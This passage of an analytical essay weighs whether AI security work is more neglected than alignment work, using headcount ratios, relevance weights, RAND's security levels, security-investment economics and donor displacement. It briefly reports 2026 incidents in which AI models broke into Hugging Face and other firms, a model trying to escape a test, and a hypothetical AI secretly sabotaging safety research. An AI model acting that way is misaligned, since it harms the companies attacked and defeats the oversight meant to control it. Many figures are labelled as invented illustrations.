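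The policy list seems to have the opposite problem. It counts 25 FTE at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, but someone there guessed that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of very powerful AI. The list also omits RAND, which Chaver gives as an example of a mature security policy group. Adding the 500 to alignment would be a mistake in any case, because governance staff may work on security standards, alignment research or neither. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for example, has 20 FTE on the policy list, and Chaver also names it as a contributor to securing critical infrastructure.

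An older estimate shows how much the answer can depend on method. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*, a December 2022 post, put the number working directly on reducing existential risk from AI at about 400, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. The author estimated the technical workforce in three ways:

| Method in 2022 | Mean (FTE) | 90% interval |
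|---|---|---|
| Staff listed in AI Watch, a database of organizations and people | 196 | 76–536 |
| Gavin Leech's estimate, which includes a share of academic research | 580 | 125–1,848 |
| Stephen McAleese's list of organizations | 267 | 110–552 |

The geometric mean of the three estimates is about 310. The author excluded people still training for the field, engineers whose systems might help safety research but were built mainly for something else, and work that affected existential risk only indirectly. Most of the gap between 196 and 580 probably comes from how much academic work each method includes, the same problem that arises with backdoor researchers in security. The post also estimated that about 770 more people worked in supporting roles, but the interval runs from 2 to 2,357, so the estimate is almost uninformative.

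The author spent about two days on the estimate and thought more work would hardly affect any decision. An earlier version had put the total at 300, and the field looked highly neglected either way. A rough estimate was reasonable for deciding whether AI safety as a whole deserved more people. It's less reassuring when alignment's headcount, A, is the numerator of A/S, since a threefold disagreement about A changes the ratio threefold.

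One commenter on the post objected to the category of people "directly working" on existential risk. The commenter wrote that many others do technically indistinguishable work, and that there isn't much consensus about which work reduces the risk.

### How few people count as aligning superintelligence

*PSA* counts only direct work on superintelligent AI. It names the Alignment Research Center, a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered people at universities or working alone. It describes evaluations, AI control, policy and much of the science of how models behave as indirect work. After the post drew criticism, the authors called their original title unnecessarily provocative but kept the claim that little work "unarguably" aims at superintelligence.

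The 2025 tally is consistent with this. It lists only 12 active FTE under theoretical safety research and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals). Adding some of DeepMind's staff and the independent researchers might bring the number to 25, but that is a guess.

One commenter replying to the post estimates that "a few hundred" people do direct alignment work. This count includes people who develop ways to supervise models on tasks too hard for humans to check, study why models learn unintended behaviour, or try to make current models honest. The commenter thinks much of what they learn will still apply to more powerful systems, and that it would be a stretch to say incremental work isn't alignment. The commenter also suggests that one of the best ways to work on alignment may be to build misaligned models deliberately and study them, which would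 fall closer to the indirect side under the post's division.

Another commenter points out that the post conflates finding a method that works at any level of capability with finding one that works for the first superintelligent systems, which could then help align their successors. The second might be much easier, and current research looks more relevant to it. The commenter also asks why the post includes DeepMind's work on debate, where AI systems argue in front of a judge, since that method isn't expected to work at every level of capability either.

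The disagreement is mostly about whether lessons from today's models will carry over to superintelligent ones, so counting people more carefully would not settle it. Someone who thinks the lessons won't carry over should use a very small A, and someone who thinks they will should use an A of several hundred.

### The range of ratios

These counts give very different values of A/S:

| Alignment count (A) | Five shortlisted problems (S = 50) | All twelve areas, low (S = 260) | All twelve areas, high (S = 500) |
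|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety and governance: 1,100 | 22 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Technical safety: 600 | 12 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Direct alignment, taking "a few hundred" as 300 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Superintelligence only: 25 (a guess) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

With equal value weights and logarithmic returns, each entry also equals the ratio of security's marginal return to alignment's. The familiar 12 comes from counting alignment generously and security strictly. Counting both generously gives 1.2 to 2.3, and counting both as strictly as possible gives 0.5.

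The most extreme combinations deserve little weight, because few people would call all 1,100 safety and governance staff alignment researchers, and watermarking is not AI security. If A counts only people working directly on alignment, and S only people protecting AI models, code and hardware, A is perhaps 300 to 450 and S perhaps 50 to 175. The ratio is then between about 2 and 9. Security still looks like the smaller field, though by less than in the running example.

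### Matching the value to the count

A narrow count is fine if the value weight covers the same narrow problem. To see how much a mismatch matters, suppose that a 100% increase in work on all twelve areas of security would do 100 units of good, 40 of them from the five shortlisted problems. Suppose also that a 100% increase in alignment work would do 100 units, 20 of them from the 25 people who work only on superintelligence. All four values are invented.

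| Invented values | Value weight | FTE | Good per extra worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, all areas | 100 | 500 | 0.20 |
| Security, shortlist | 40 | 50 | 0.80 |
| Security, mismatched | 100 | 50 | 2.00 |
| Alignment, all technical safety | 100 | 600 | 0.17 |
| Alignment, superintelligence only | 20 | 25 | 0.80 |
| Alignment, mismatched | 100 | 25 | 4.00 |

An advocate for security who compares the mismatched 2.00 with alignment's 0.17 gets a 12-fold advantage. With consistent boundaries, the shortlist has a 4.8-fold advantage over the whole of technical safety, and security as a whole has only a 1.2-fold advantage. An advocate for alignment can do the same by crediting 25 theorists with all the value of aligned AI, which gives alignment a figure twice as high as security's mismatched one.

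The mistake is easy to make in security because people usually care about it for broad reasons. Donors worry about terrorists using AI to build weapons, or about a government using a stolen model to seize power. Chaver's five problems cover only some of the ways those things could happen. A terrorist may not need to steal a model if a sufficiently capable one can be downloaded, and protecting weights inside a company doesn't prevent that. Her shortlist includes controls on how people use open models, but only 2 to 10 people work on them, so most of the people she counts are working on other problems.

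In alignment, the value of a safe superintelligence depends on many people outside the narrow count. If the incremental researchers are right that their lessons will carry over, they deserve part of the credit, and the theorists' value weight should be smaller. If they are wrong, nearly all the value belongs to the small group of theorists, and the figure of 4.00 is close to correct. The value weight and the headcount both depend on whether those lessons carry over, so one can't choose them independently.

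Another consistent approach is 80,000 Hours' framework, which usually counts only the people who set out to solve a problem and corrects for everyone else in the tractability factor. For example, few researchers try directly to prevent ageing, but a great deal of general biomedical research helps, so doubling the direct effort would add less to total progress than the small headcount suggests. Similarly, one could keep S at 50 and lower V_S to allow for backdoor researchers and corporate security teams. The small headcount would still favour security, but the lower V_S would cancel much of that advantage.

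A whole field may also be the wrong thing to compare. In the matched figures, the 0.20 for security is an average of 0.80 on the shortlist and 0.13 elsewhere, but a donor would compare the best available projects in each field. Differences within a field can be as large as those between fields. On Chaver's midpoints, about 40 people work on tampering and 3 on rogue deployments, a ratio of 13. With logarithmic returns and equal value weights, moving someone from tampering to rogue deployments would gain about as much as moving someone from alignment to security in the running example. However, the 3 is the midpoint of an estimate of "1–5", which is weak support for that conclusion.

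### Work already done

In Cotton-Barratt's model, returns depend on how much work has already been done, which a headcount only approximates. The technical workforce in the tally has grown by about 21% a year. If it had always grown at that rate, a workforce of 600 people today would have accumulated about 3,150 worker-years of research.

Nobody seems to have published a growth rate for AI security, but the field was tiny not long ago. The speaker in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* recalls that in 2022 he and one colleague, both part time, were Anthropic's entire security team. If security has grown by 50% a year (an invented figure) to reach its current 50 people, the field has done only about 120 worker-years of work. Alignment's past work would then be about 26 times security's, more than twice the ratio of headcounts.

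Two adjustments bring this number back down. Some old alignment research has probably lost its value as AI systems changed. One commenter on *PSA* says theoretical alignment is in a slump because it is hard to see how it fits into the development of current language models, though another replies that the Alignment Research Center's methods are meant for those models. Chaver argues that security work depends less on how an AI system is built, so it should stay useful longer. If a fifth of past alignment work became irrelevant each year and no security work did, the stock of useful alignment work would be about 1,450 worker-years and the ratio would return to 12.

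The larger adjustment depends on how far back we count a field's work. Encryption, access control and tamper-resistant hardware all existed before frontier models. Suppose conventional security has produced 100,000 relevant worker-years and 1% of that effort carries over to AI. That adds 1,000 worker-years to security's 120, and the ratio falls from 26 to 2.8. Both inputs are invented, but even a 1% relevance weight can add far more worker-years than the specialists have contributed. Alignment also inherits results from general machine learning, so a fair comparison would have to weight that work too.

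Inherited techniques can raise the returns to new work as well as lower them. The easy discoveries may already have been made, but a new engineer also has methods that work on the first day. The formula counts past work only as lowering the next worker's returns, so it poorly describes a field where much of the job is adapting known methods to a new setting.

### AI systems as workers

Neither Chaver's survey nor the 2025 tally counts work done by AI. Guido reports that his firm went from finding 15 bugs a week to 200 on some projects after it reorganized around AI tools. This is a company's account of its best cases, and a bug count doesn't measure severity. But if it is even roughly typical, a security engineer in 2026 can do far more of some kinds of work than one person in a headcount used to represent.

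That doesn't necessarily invalidate the arithmetic. Suppose AI tools triple what everyone in security gets done. The next engineer does three times as much, but so does the rest of the field, and under logarithmic returns each piece of work is then worth a third as much. The two effects cancel, so the marginal return per engineer is still V_S/S. Headcount remains a usable input as long as AI multiplies what people do.

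A count of humans alone stops being usable when AI systems work largely on their own, because they then add to the field's workforce. If each field gains AI labour equivalent to 500 people (an invented figure), the ratio of alignment to security labour falls from 12 (600 to 50) to 2 (1,100 to 550). Adding equal AI labour to both fields always moves the ratio closer to 1, and here it removes most of security's advantage from being the smaller field. If all 500 were in security, the ratio would be about 1.1.

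At present, security work at firms like Guido's seems closer to the first case. He says the bottleneck has moved from finding bugs to judging them, which suggests that each project still needs people. Bug-finding may also be unusually easy to hand over to AI, because you can often check a suspected bug by trying to exploit it. Alignment researchers rarely have such a clear test of whether an idea works, though *PSA* notes that many of them work on current and next-generation models in the hope that those models will help align later ones.

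*Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* describes a different effect, in which cheap AI labour could make it possible to afford protections that are too expensive with human staff, either because they take too much labour or because the people doing the monitoring would need to be monitored themselves. This would raise V_S in the formula, since a field with more good options gains more from growing, and would strengthen the case for security even as AI workers crowded the field.

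The amount of AI labour to count also depends on whether anyone can trust it. *Key problems in AI infrastructure* considers an AI system that does most of a company's research while secretly sabotaging its safety work. A thousand such systems would add nothing to A and might reduce it. Chaver's table puts the number of people designing ways to use untrusted AI safely at 5 to 15, and part of what they produce is alignment research that others can rely on.

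## What corporate security budgets cover

The count of 50 people in AI security leaves out most of the staff who protect AI companies' own systems. A critic can therefore object that companies already spend heavily on the problem, and that the field looks small only because those staff are not counted.

RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of that spending for almost nothing. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) describe one side of the debate, which is that developers have commercial and reputational reasons to guard their models, many have the money and expertise to do so without help, and several have published commitments to tighten security as their models improve.

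### What companies disclose

The objection is hard to test because frontier developers publish little about their security teams. The best staff figure is from February 2024, when *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* reported that Anthropic's security team had grown to "a few dozen people" and would soon double. No developer appears to have published a comparable figure for 2025 or 2026, or a security budget for any year.

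Other figures are indirect. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025) describes a task force of around 40 people from across the industry that aims to make SL5, RAND's highest security level, available to American AI companies within three years. Its members may well have other jobs, so the task force could amount to far fewer than 40 full-time equivalents. AI security start-ups are mostly private companies that don't publish accounts, and nobody has published a reliable total for their spending. Chaver's estimate of about 200 people in red-teaming probably includes many of their staff.

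Spending in other industries doesn't help much either, because the result depends on what counts as the IT budget. In *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, a 2015 study for the US Department of Homeland Security, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues interviewed executives and found that their firms spent 3% to 12% of their IT budgets on cybersecurity. Suppose an AI developer spends $10 billion on computing and $100 million on office systems. That range gives $300 million to $1.2 billion if the IT budget means computing costs, but only $3 million to $12 million if it means office systems.

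### Weighting corporate work

One way to include corporate security is to count only the part that bears on the problem:

effective resources = outside work + w × corporate work

Here w is the relevance weight. Suppose that all 50 specialists in the running example work outside the developers, and that the developers employ 1,000 security staff (an invented figure). If w is 0.1, the corporate staff add 100 effective FTE, for a total of 150. With 600 people in alignment, the ratio of alignment to security falls from 12 to 4.

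| Relevance weight (w) | Effective security FTE | Ratio of alignment to security |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 350 | 1.7 |
| 0.55 | 600 | 1 |

Under logarithmic returns, another outside specialist now adds V_S/150 instead of V_S/50. Another corporate generalist adds a tenth of that, because only a tenth of the generalist's work counts.

The method breaks down when corporate spending is very large and only a tiny part of it is relevant. Suppose the world spends roughly $200 billion a year on cybersecurity. If 0.2% of that helped to protect advanced AI, the relevant spending would be $400 million, about the upper limit of Fox's estimate of what the world spends on alignment. If 0.02% did, it would be $40 million. Banks and hospitals pay for tools that AI companies also use, so the right share is above zero, but nobody can estimate it to a tenth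 of a percentage point.

Corporate work on alignment should also be counted and weighted by relevance. The figure of 600 for alignment includes only 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Suppose these companies have 1,000 people who train models to behave as intended, and 30% of their work is relevant (both figures are invented). Alignment then has 515 FTE outside the three companies and 300 inside them, or 815 in total. That is 5.4 times the 150 effective FTE in security. Weighting corporate work in security but keeping the figure of 600 for alignment would give a ratio of 4, which understates security's relative neglect.

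Which security spending counts as relevant also depends on who might attack. Much of a corporate security team's work protects passwords, email and customer records. That work stops many criminals but may do little to stop a foreign intelligence agency.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale defines each security level by the attackers that a system at that level can probably withstand. To set the levels, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and drew up a list of protections for each level. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

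| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Guarded data centres, logs of sensitive activity |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
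| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a fully isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

Estimates of developers' security levels have risen slowly since the 2024 talk, which put most of them at SL2 or SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart thought that most were finishing SL2 and moving firmly to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 post, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3. These are informed judgements by people in the field, and none is based on a published audit.

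The same post describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that even SL3 has been reached. An unauthorized group used a contractor's access to get to the company's Mythos Preview model on the day of the model's limited release. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, so the incident doesn't show that Anthropic had failed to reach SL3. But RAND's requirements for that level include suppliers' security, and this group apparently got in through a supplier.

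A company at SL3 could spend far more and still be vulnerable to attacks by states. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. Eight are probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. RAND warns that extra spending on one category does not make up for gaps in another, because an attacker can choose the weakest point.

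Suppose, using invented figures, that a state has nine independent routes into a developer, each with a 20% chance of working in a given year, and that criminals can use only three of them. The criminals have a 49% chance of getting in that year, and the state has an 87% chance. If the developer completely closes the three routes that criminals can use, the criminals' chance drops to zero, but the state's falls only to 74%. A developer could therefore spend an enormous amount on security, and spend it well from its own point of view, without doing much about the state attackers that most advocates of AI security worry about.

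According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter, and Chinese hackers still obtained many of the designs by attacking less secure contractors. RAND lists Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. A previously unknown flaw in a web browser might cost a state $500,000 to find or buy, but the state can then reuse it against other targets for much less.

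A single relevance weight is misleading because corporate security work can help more against criminals than against states. If 80% of the work of 1,000 corporate staff helps against criminals, security has 850 effective FTE against that threat, more than the 600 in alignment. If only 5% of it helps against states, security has 100 effective FTE against them, a sixth of alignment's total. Under these assumptions, the critic is right about criminals, but security against states is still more neglected than alignment, as the advocate claims.

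Still, a weight near zero would be wrong even for states. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that ordinary, well-run security systems make the more advanced protections possible. A specialist's isolated network for model weights won't help if the company has left an extra copy on an ordinary server. Ordinary corporate security therefore makes the specialist's work more useful, and the weighting formula leaves out this effect.

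Companies also have to protect ideas, which are harder to contain than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the five levels to the techniques behind AI progress, which researchers can give away in conversation or at a conference. The first two levels involve standard practices that add little burden to daily work and that most frontier developers may already follow. The top two could require shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and some measures may be impossible without government help. A security budget that covers the lower levels is therefore little evidence of whether a company will pay for the higher ones.

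### What the next dollar is worth

The value of adding to a company's security spending depends on why the company stopped spending where it did, so it can't be worked out from the amount spent alone, even if that amount is known exactly.

Suppose a company would lose L_p if someone stole its best model, and society as a whole, including the company, would lose L_s. Write p(z) for the chance of a theft when the company spends z on security. The company wants to minimize its spending plus its expected loss:

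z + p(z) × L_p

A company should keep spending on security as long as another dollar reduces its expected loss from theft by more than a dollar. If a theft would cost the company L_p dollars, it should stop when another dollar would reduce the chance of theft by only 1/L_p, because that dollar saves the company exactly one dollar. If the theft would cost society L_s dollars, the same reduction saves society L_s/L_p dollars in expectation.

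Suppose, for illustration, that society would lose $4 trillion and the company $400 billion. The company stops adding to its security budget when another dollar would save it only a dollar, and at that point another dollar would save society $10. This is true whether the company spends $100 million or $1 billion, as long as the losses are still $4 trillion and $400 billion.

The standard economic model of security spending comes from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In the model, a company has information with a certain vulnerability, which is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, and it chooses how much to spend on reducing that chance. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later paper on the model, explains that the company should spend until the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. For the two families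 of vulnerability curves that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best budget never exceeds about 37% (1/e) of the expected loss. The limit depends on the shape of the curve, and other assumptions allow spending of up to 100% of the expected loss.

One of the simplest curves in the model is p(z) = v/(1 + αz), where z is security spending, v is the chance of theft with no spending, and α measures how effectively spending reduces that chance. The table applies this curve to three companies, each with v = 1% a year and the same losses as above. They differ only in how much it costs to halve the chance of theft.

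| Cost of halving the initial risk | Company's best budget | Remaining annual risk | Next dollar saves the company | Next dollar saves society | Best budget for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 0.5% | $1 | $10 | $5.3 billion |
| $40 million | $360 million | 0.1% | $1 | $10 | $1.2 billion |
| $10 million | $190 million | 0.05% | $1 | $10 | $620 million |

The first company spends over five times as much as the third, but an extra dollar does the same good at both. Returns fall more slowly at the first company, however. If each company spent another $100 million, the last dollar would save society about $9 at the first and about $4.40 at the third. In this example, the company with the larger budget can also absorb more money, because both follow from its risk being more expensive to reduce.

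The example also shows why the weighting method can mislead. The value weight, V_S, is the good done per proportional increase in resources. At the first company, 1% more spending is $10 million and saves society about $100 million, while at the third it is $1.9 million and saves about $19 million. The value weight rises in proportion to the budget, so the marginal return stays the same. Adding corporate staff to S while leaving V_S unchanged would instead imply that a larger corporate effort lowers the value of the next worker. The method works only if one estimates V_S for the enlarged field, including everything the companies already do.

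Gordon and colleagues extended the model to externalities, the losses that a breach imposes on others. Replacing the company's loss with society's raises the 37% ceiling in proportion, so in the example the ceiling on annual spending rises from about $1.5 billion to about $15 billion. The executives they interviewed gave little or no weight to externalities when deciding how much to spend, which supports the assumption that companies look mainly at their own losses.

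The size of L_s/L_p is harder to establish. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so the ratio grows with the possible damage. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes an example from the policy writer Dean Ball in which a cyberattack using an Anthropic model does $5 trillion of damage when the company is worth $800 billion. Even if the attack wiped out the company, the ratio would be about 6. The ratio falls as the company's value rises, so a figure based on last year's valuation may be too high.

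In practice, a theft might cost the company much less than its whole value. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the public might never learn of a breach, and then the company could escape any financial or reputational harm while its users and national security suffered. If half of all thefts stayed hidden and cost the company nothing, its average loss in the example would drop to $200 billion and the next dollar would save society $20. In case studies of Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase, Gordon and colleagues found that major breaches often hurt that year's earnings but usually had no significant long-term effect on measures such as the share price. Those companies lost customer data or security secrets, but a stolen frontier model could hurt its owner more by helping a competitor.

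The ratio also varies between protections. A ransomware attack that stops a company from serving its customers mostly hurts the company, so the company has good reason to prevent it. A state that quietly copies a model may do the company little harm and the public a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dollar spent against ransomware saves the company $1.00 and society $1.50, while a dollar spent against quiet copying saves the company $0.20 and society $30. The company will pay for protection against ransomware but not against copying, so an outside funder should pay only for protection against copying, provided the company doesn't respond by cutting its own spending.

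The same reasoning applies to alignment, so it does not yet favour security. Developers also choose how much to spend on making their models behave, and a serious alignment failure could cost society more than it costs the company. Suppose such a failure would cost society $8 trillion and the company its entire value of $400 billion. If the company chose its alignment budget by the same rule, the next dollar spent on alignment would save society $20, twice as much as the next dollar spent on security. This comparison does not depend on the number of people in each field. To argue for security on these grounds, one would have to show that developers bear a smaller share of the losses from theft than from misalignment.

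### When companies stop at the wrong point

The rule assumes that a company judges its risks correctly, can buy security a dollar at a time, and has no costs beyond the budget. All three assumptions are likely to be false for AI companies.

In a survey by Gordon and colleagues, companies of every kind had trouble estimating future losses from breaches, and chief financial officers were less confident about it than the heads of IT and security. If a developer believes the risk is a third of its true level, it will stop spending on security when another dollar appears to save it $1 but really saves it $3. In the running example, that dollar would save society $30. If the developer believes the risk is three times its true level, it will stop when another dollar really saves it about $0.33 and society about $3.30.

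The case studies suggest that underestimates are common, since all four firms sharply increased their spending right after a breach. Some of that may have been overreaction. Waiting can also be sensible when a company expects to learn more about the threat and cannot recover what it spends. But waiting works badly against spies, because RAND notes that most advanced intrusions persist for years before anyone discovers them. A developer that waits for a breach to spend more may therefore wait until long after the theft.

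Much of the protection against states also requires large investments. At SL4 a developer may have to change how it builds its data centres, and partly isolating a network may do little to stop a state. Suppose a rebuild costs $2 billion and would reduce the company's expected losses by $1.5 billion and society's by $15 billion. The company refuses, and adding $10 million to its security budget doesn't change that. If $100 million of research then lowers the cost of the rebuild to $1.4 billion, the company goes ahead, and society avoids $15 billion of expected losses for a total of $1.5 billion. The next dollar can therefore be worth a great deal as part of a research project even when it would achieve nothing in a general security budget.

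Brundage thinks the largest cost of security is slower work, which is not included in any security budget. If fewer employees can use the weights, fewer can contribute to the project, and if teams cannot discuss their methods, mistakes may go unnoticed for longer. Thiergart says the extreme secrecy of classified government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Suppose a protection needs $20 million of equipment and causes product delays that cost the company $80 million, but would save the company $60 million in expected losses and society $600 million. A donor who paid for all the equipment still couldn't persuade the company to adopt the protection, because the delays alone would cost more than the company would save.

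Mitch and colleagues argue that a developer may have reason not to invest in security if it expects its rivals not to, because it would fall behind. The speaker in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* guesses that reaching SL5 would take about a third of a developer's total budget, though he says the estimate isn't well calibrated. He thinks existing incentives might get developers to SL3 and some of them to SL4, but probably no further.

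Brundage therefore recommends that governments and philanthropists pay for tools that many companies can share. One is confidential computing, in which hardware protects data while a program is using it. Another is a set of free, well-documented designs that would let employees work with a model without being able to copy its weights. A single developer has too little reason to pay for such tools, because its competitors would get much of the benefit. Shared tools would also reduce the delay that makes security expensive, whereas a grant towards a company's ordinary security costs would not.

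## How companies respond to outside money

The value of a donation to AI security depends on whether the company would have paid for the work itself. Suppose a company plans to spend $360 million on security, the best budget for one of the companies in the earlier example, and a donor gives it $50 million worth of the same protections. The company still wants $360 million of protection, so it cuts its own spending to $310 million. The chance of theft doesn't change, and the company saves $50 million.

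Here the displacement rate, d, is 1. If the company cuts its spending by less than it receives, some of the donation still adds to security, and the value of an outside dollar is

marginal value × (1 − d)

A dollar that would save society $10 if all of it went to extra security saves $5 at d = 0.5 and $1 at d = 0.9.

The company may also pay the money it saves to its shareholders or use it to train more capable models, which some donors consider harmful. If each saved dollar does $0.50 of harm (an invented figure), the donated dollar is worth $0.55 at d = 0.9. If each saved dollar does more than about $1.11 of harm, the donation makes things worse.

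A donation can also displace a company's future spending. Suppose a donor pays for a tool that will be useful for five years, and the developer would otherwise have bought it six months later. The donor has added only six of the sixty months of protection, so d is 0.9, even though the company had budgeted nothing for the tool when the donor paid.

### The theory of shared goods

Economists have studied the same problem in charitable giving. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) models people who each decide how much to give towards something they all share. If a little wealth passes from one giver to another, the first gives less, the second gives more, and the total stays the same. The total changes only when the transfer is large enough to change who gives.

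*Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), a set of lecture notes, applies this reasoning to a government that taxes two households and spends the money on a good they already contribute to. The spending has no effect unless it reduces the households' own contributions to zero. By the same logic, a donor to the developer above would have to provide more than $360 million of protection before the total rose.

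Unlike a tax-funded contribution from that government, a gift from an outside donor leaves the recipients richer. Households might spend part of this extra wealth on the shared good, which would make displacement incomplete. A company that only wants to minimize its costs has no reason to do this, because the level of security that minimizes its costs doesn't depend on how much cash it has. The simple theory therefore predicts more displacement for a company than for a household.

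The theory assumes that givers care only about the total amount given. Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, shows that this assumption has untenable implications and calls for re-examining why people contribute. The lecture notes suggest two alternatives: people may enjoy giving for its own sake (a "warm glow"), or they may benefit more from their own contribution than from other people's. In both cases, each outside dollar displaces less than a dollar of private money.

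Companies can have similar motives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic, the AI developer he runs, uses its safety practices to recruit. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in that practice. A developer that wants a reputation for security can't get one from a donor's work, so it has a reason to keep paying for its own security work.

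A donation could also displace more than its own amount. Barbieri and Malueg study a version of the model in which people have private information, and find that givers may cut back by less than the outside contribution, by the same amount, or by more. If they cut back by more, d is above 1 and the donation reduces the total.

### Evidence from research subsidies

Nobody appears to have measured d for AI security. The closest evidence comes from studies of whether companies cut their own research and development (R&D) when a government subsidizes it.

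An early review, *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, covered 35 years of statistical studies and called the findings "ambivalent". *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* later pooled 52 studies published since 2000 and corrected for journals' preference for striking results. It rejected the idea that subsidies crowd out private investment but found no evidence that they add much to it. Fornaro (2026), in *The impact of R&D policies*, reviewed about 20 years of studies and concluded that both subsidies and tax breaks draw in private money.

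Where companies do add money, the amount can be small. One pooled estimate is 7.5 cents of extra company research for each public dollar. That is a d of −0.075, which would raise the value of a dollar worth $10 to $10.75. However, *Additionality or crowding out* (2016) found that subsidies to French firms either led to no extra private research or replaced some private money. The replacement was stronger at medium to high levels of subsidy, so a donor may learn little from a small grant about what a large one would do.

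These results suggest a d near zero for research, but they don't transfer well to ordinary security. A company may hold back on research because competitors would copy the results, but that doesn't apply to securing its own employees' accounts. The studies also mostly measure spending, and Fornaro notes that the estimates become less certain for outcomes further along the innovation process. A donor to security cares about one of those later outcomes, whether anyone steals or misuses a model.

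### Incentives after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI attributed the intrusion to stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins by their own models.

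One argument from within the effective altruism community is that these incidents changed what donors should fund. AI companies pay for safety work until another dollar spent on it brings no more commercial benefit than another dollar spent on making models more capable. The incidents raised the commercial benefit of safety and security, so companies will now do more of both unprompted. Outside work similar to what a company might produce within a few months has therefore lost much of its value.

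In the theft example, suppose the developer with the $360 million budget comes to believe that a theft would cost it $800 billion instead of $400 billion, while the loss to society stays at $4 trillion. Its best budget rises to about $530 million. At that level of protection, the next dollar saves society $5, down from $10, even before any displacement.

But companies may also spend more because the danger has grown. If the chance of theft without any protection doubles from 1% to 2% a year, and the losses stay the same, the company's budget also rises to about $530 million. The next dollar still saves society $10. In both cases the larger budget suggests more displacement, because the company will probably buy more of the things a donor might have paid for.

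The best-documented case is Anthropic's. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, the company said it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the move as one of the changes that followed the incidents.

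By Anthropic's own account, the July incidents could not have caused its security spending. The effort began in early April, more than three months before OpenAI's announcement, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. Anthropic said it acted because its Mythos model had become a target for well-resourced attackers, its staff were using far more autonomous agents, and it was adding new infrastructure quickly. The move is evidence that a developer will spend heavily on security for its own reasons.

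The engineers' contribution to AI security was also smaller than it sounds. If they stayed for three months and a third of their work concerned AI security (both figures are invented), they contributed about 12 worker-years, a quarter of what the 50 specialists in the running example do in a year. Some of the results were directly relevant to AI security, though. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

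The companies' actions after July fit the argument better. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, built software that stops a model when it tries to escape a test, and moved high-risk tests to better-isolated systems. OpenAI went further and slowed much of its model development while it secured its training and testing environments, as Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. Both companies quickly worked on the kind of protection that had just failed. A donor who had planned to fund basic containment for those two companies in the autumn of 2026 would have been paying for work they were already doing.

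In November Amodei announced a larger shift. Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

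Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. But Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, notes that Amodei named the Hugging Face incident in his September essay as one of two developments that had changed his mind about slowing down. The incident may therefore have had some influence, alongside the models' growing abilities.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original training date and the new one. It adds that the company had already told prospective investors in October about a delay of more than a month, which it said was to protect against weight theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the newsletter's author believes that Anthropic did move something. Even so, most of the evidence comes from one developer that advertises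 its caution, and a donor can't assume that others are spending the same way.

### Whether preventing incidents delays regulation

The same argument also implies that safety work that prevents a visible incident may prevent the regulation that would have followed. In this account, visible incidents alarm companies, voters and governments, who then demand more safety, which leads to fewer incidents and less alarm.

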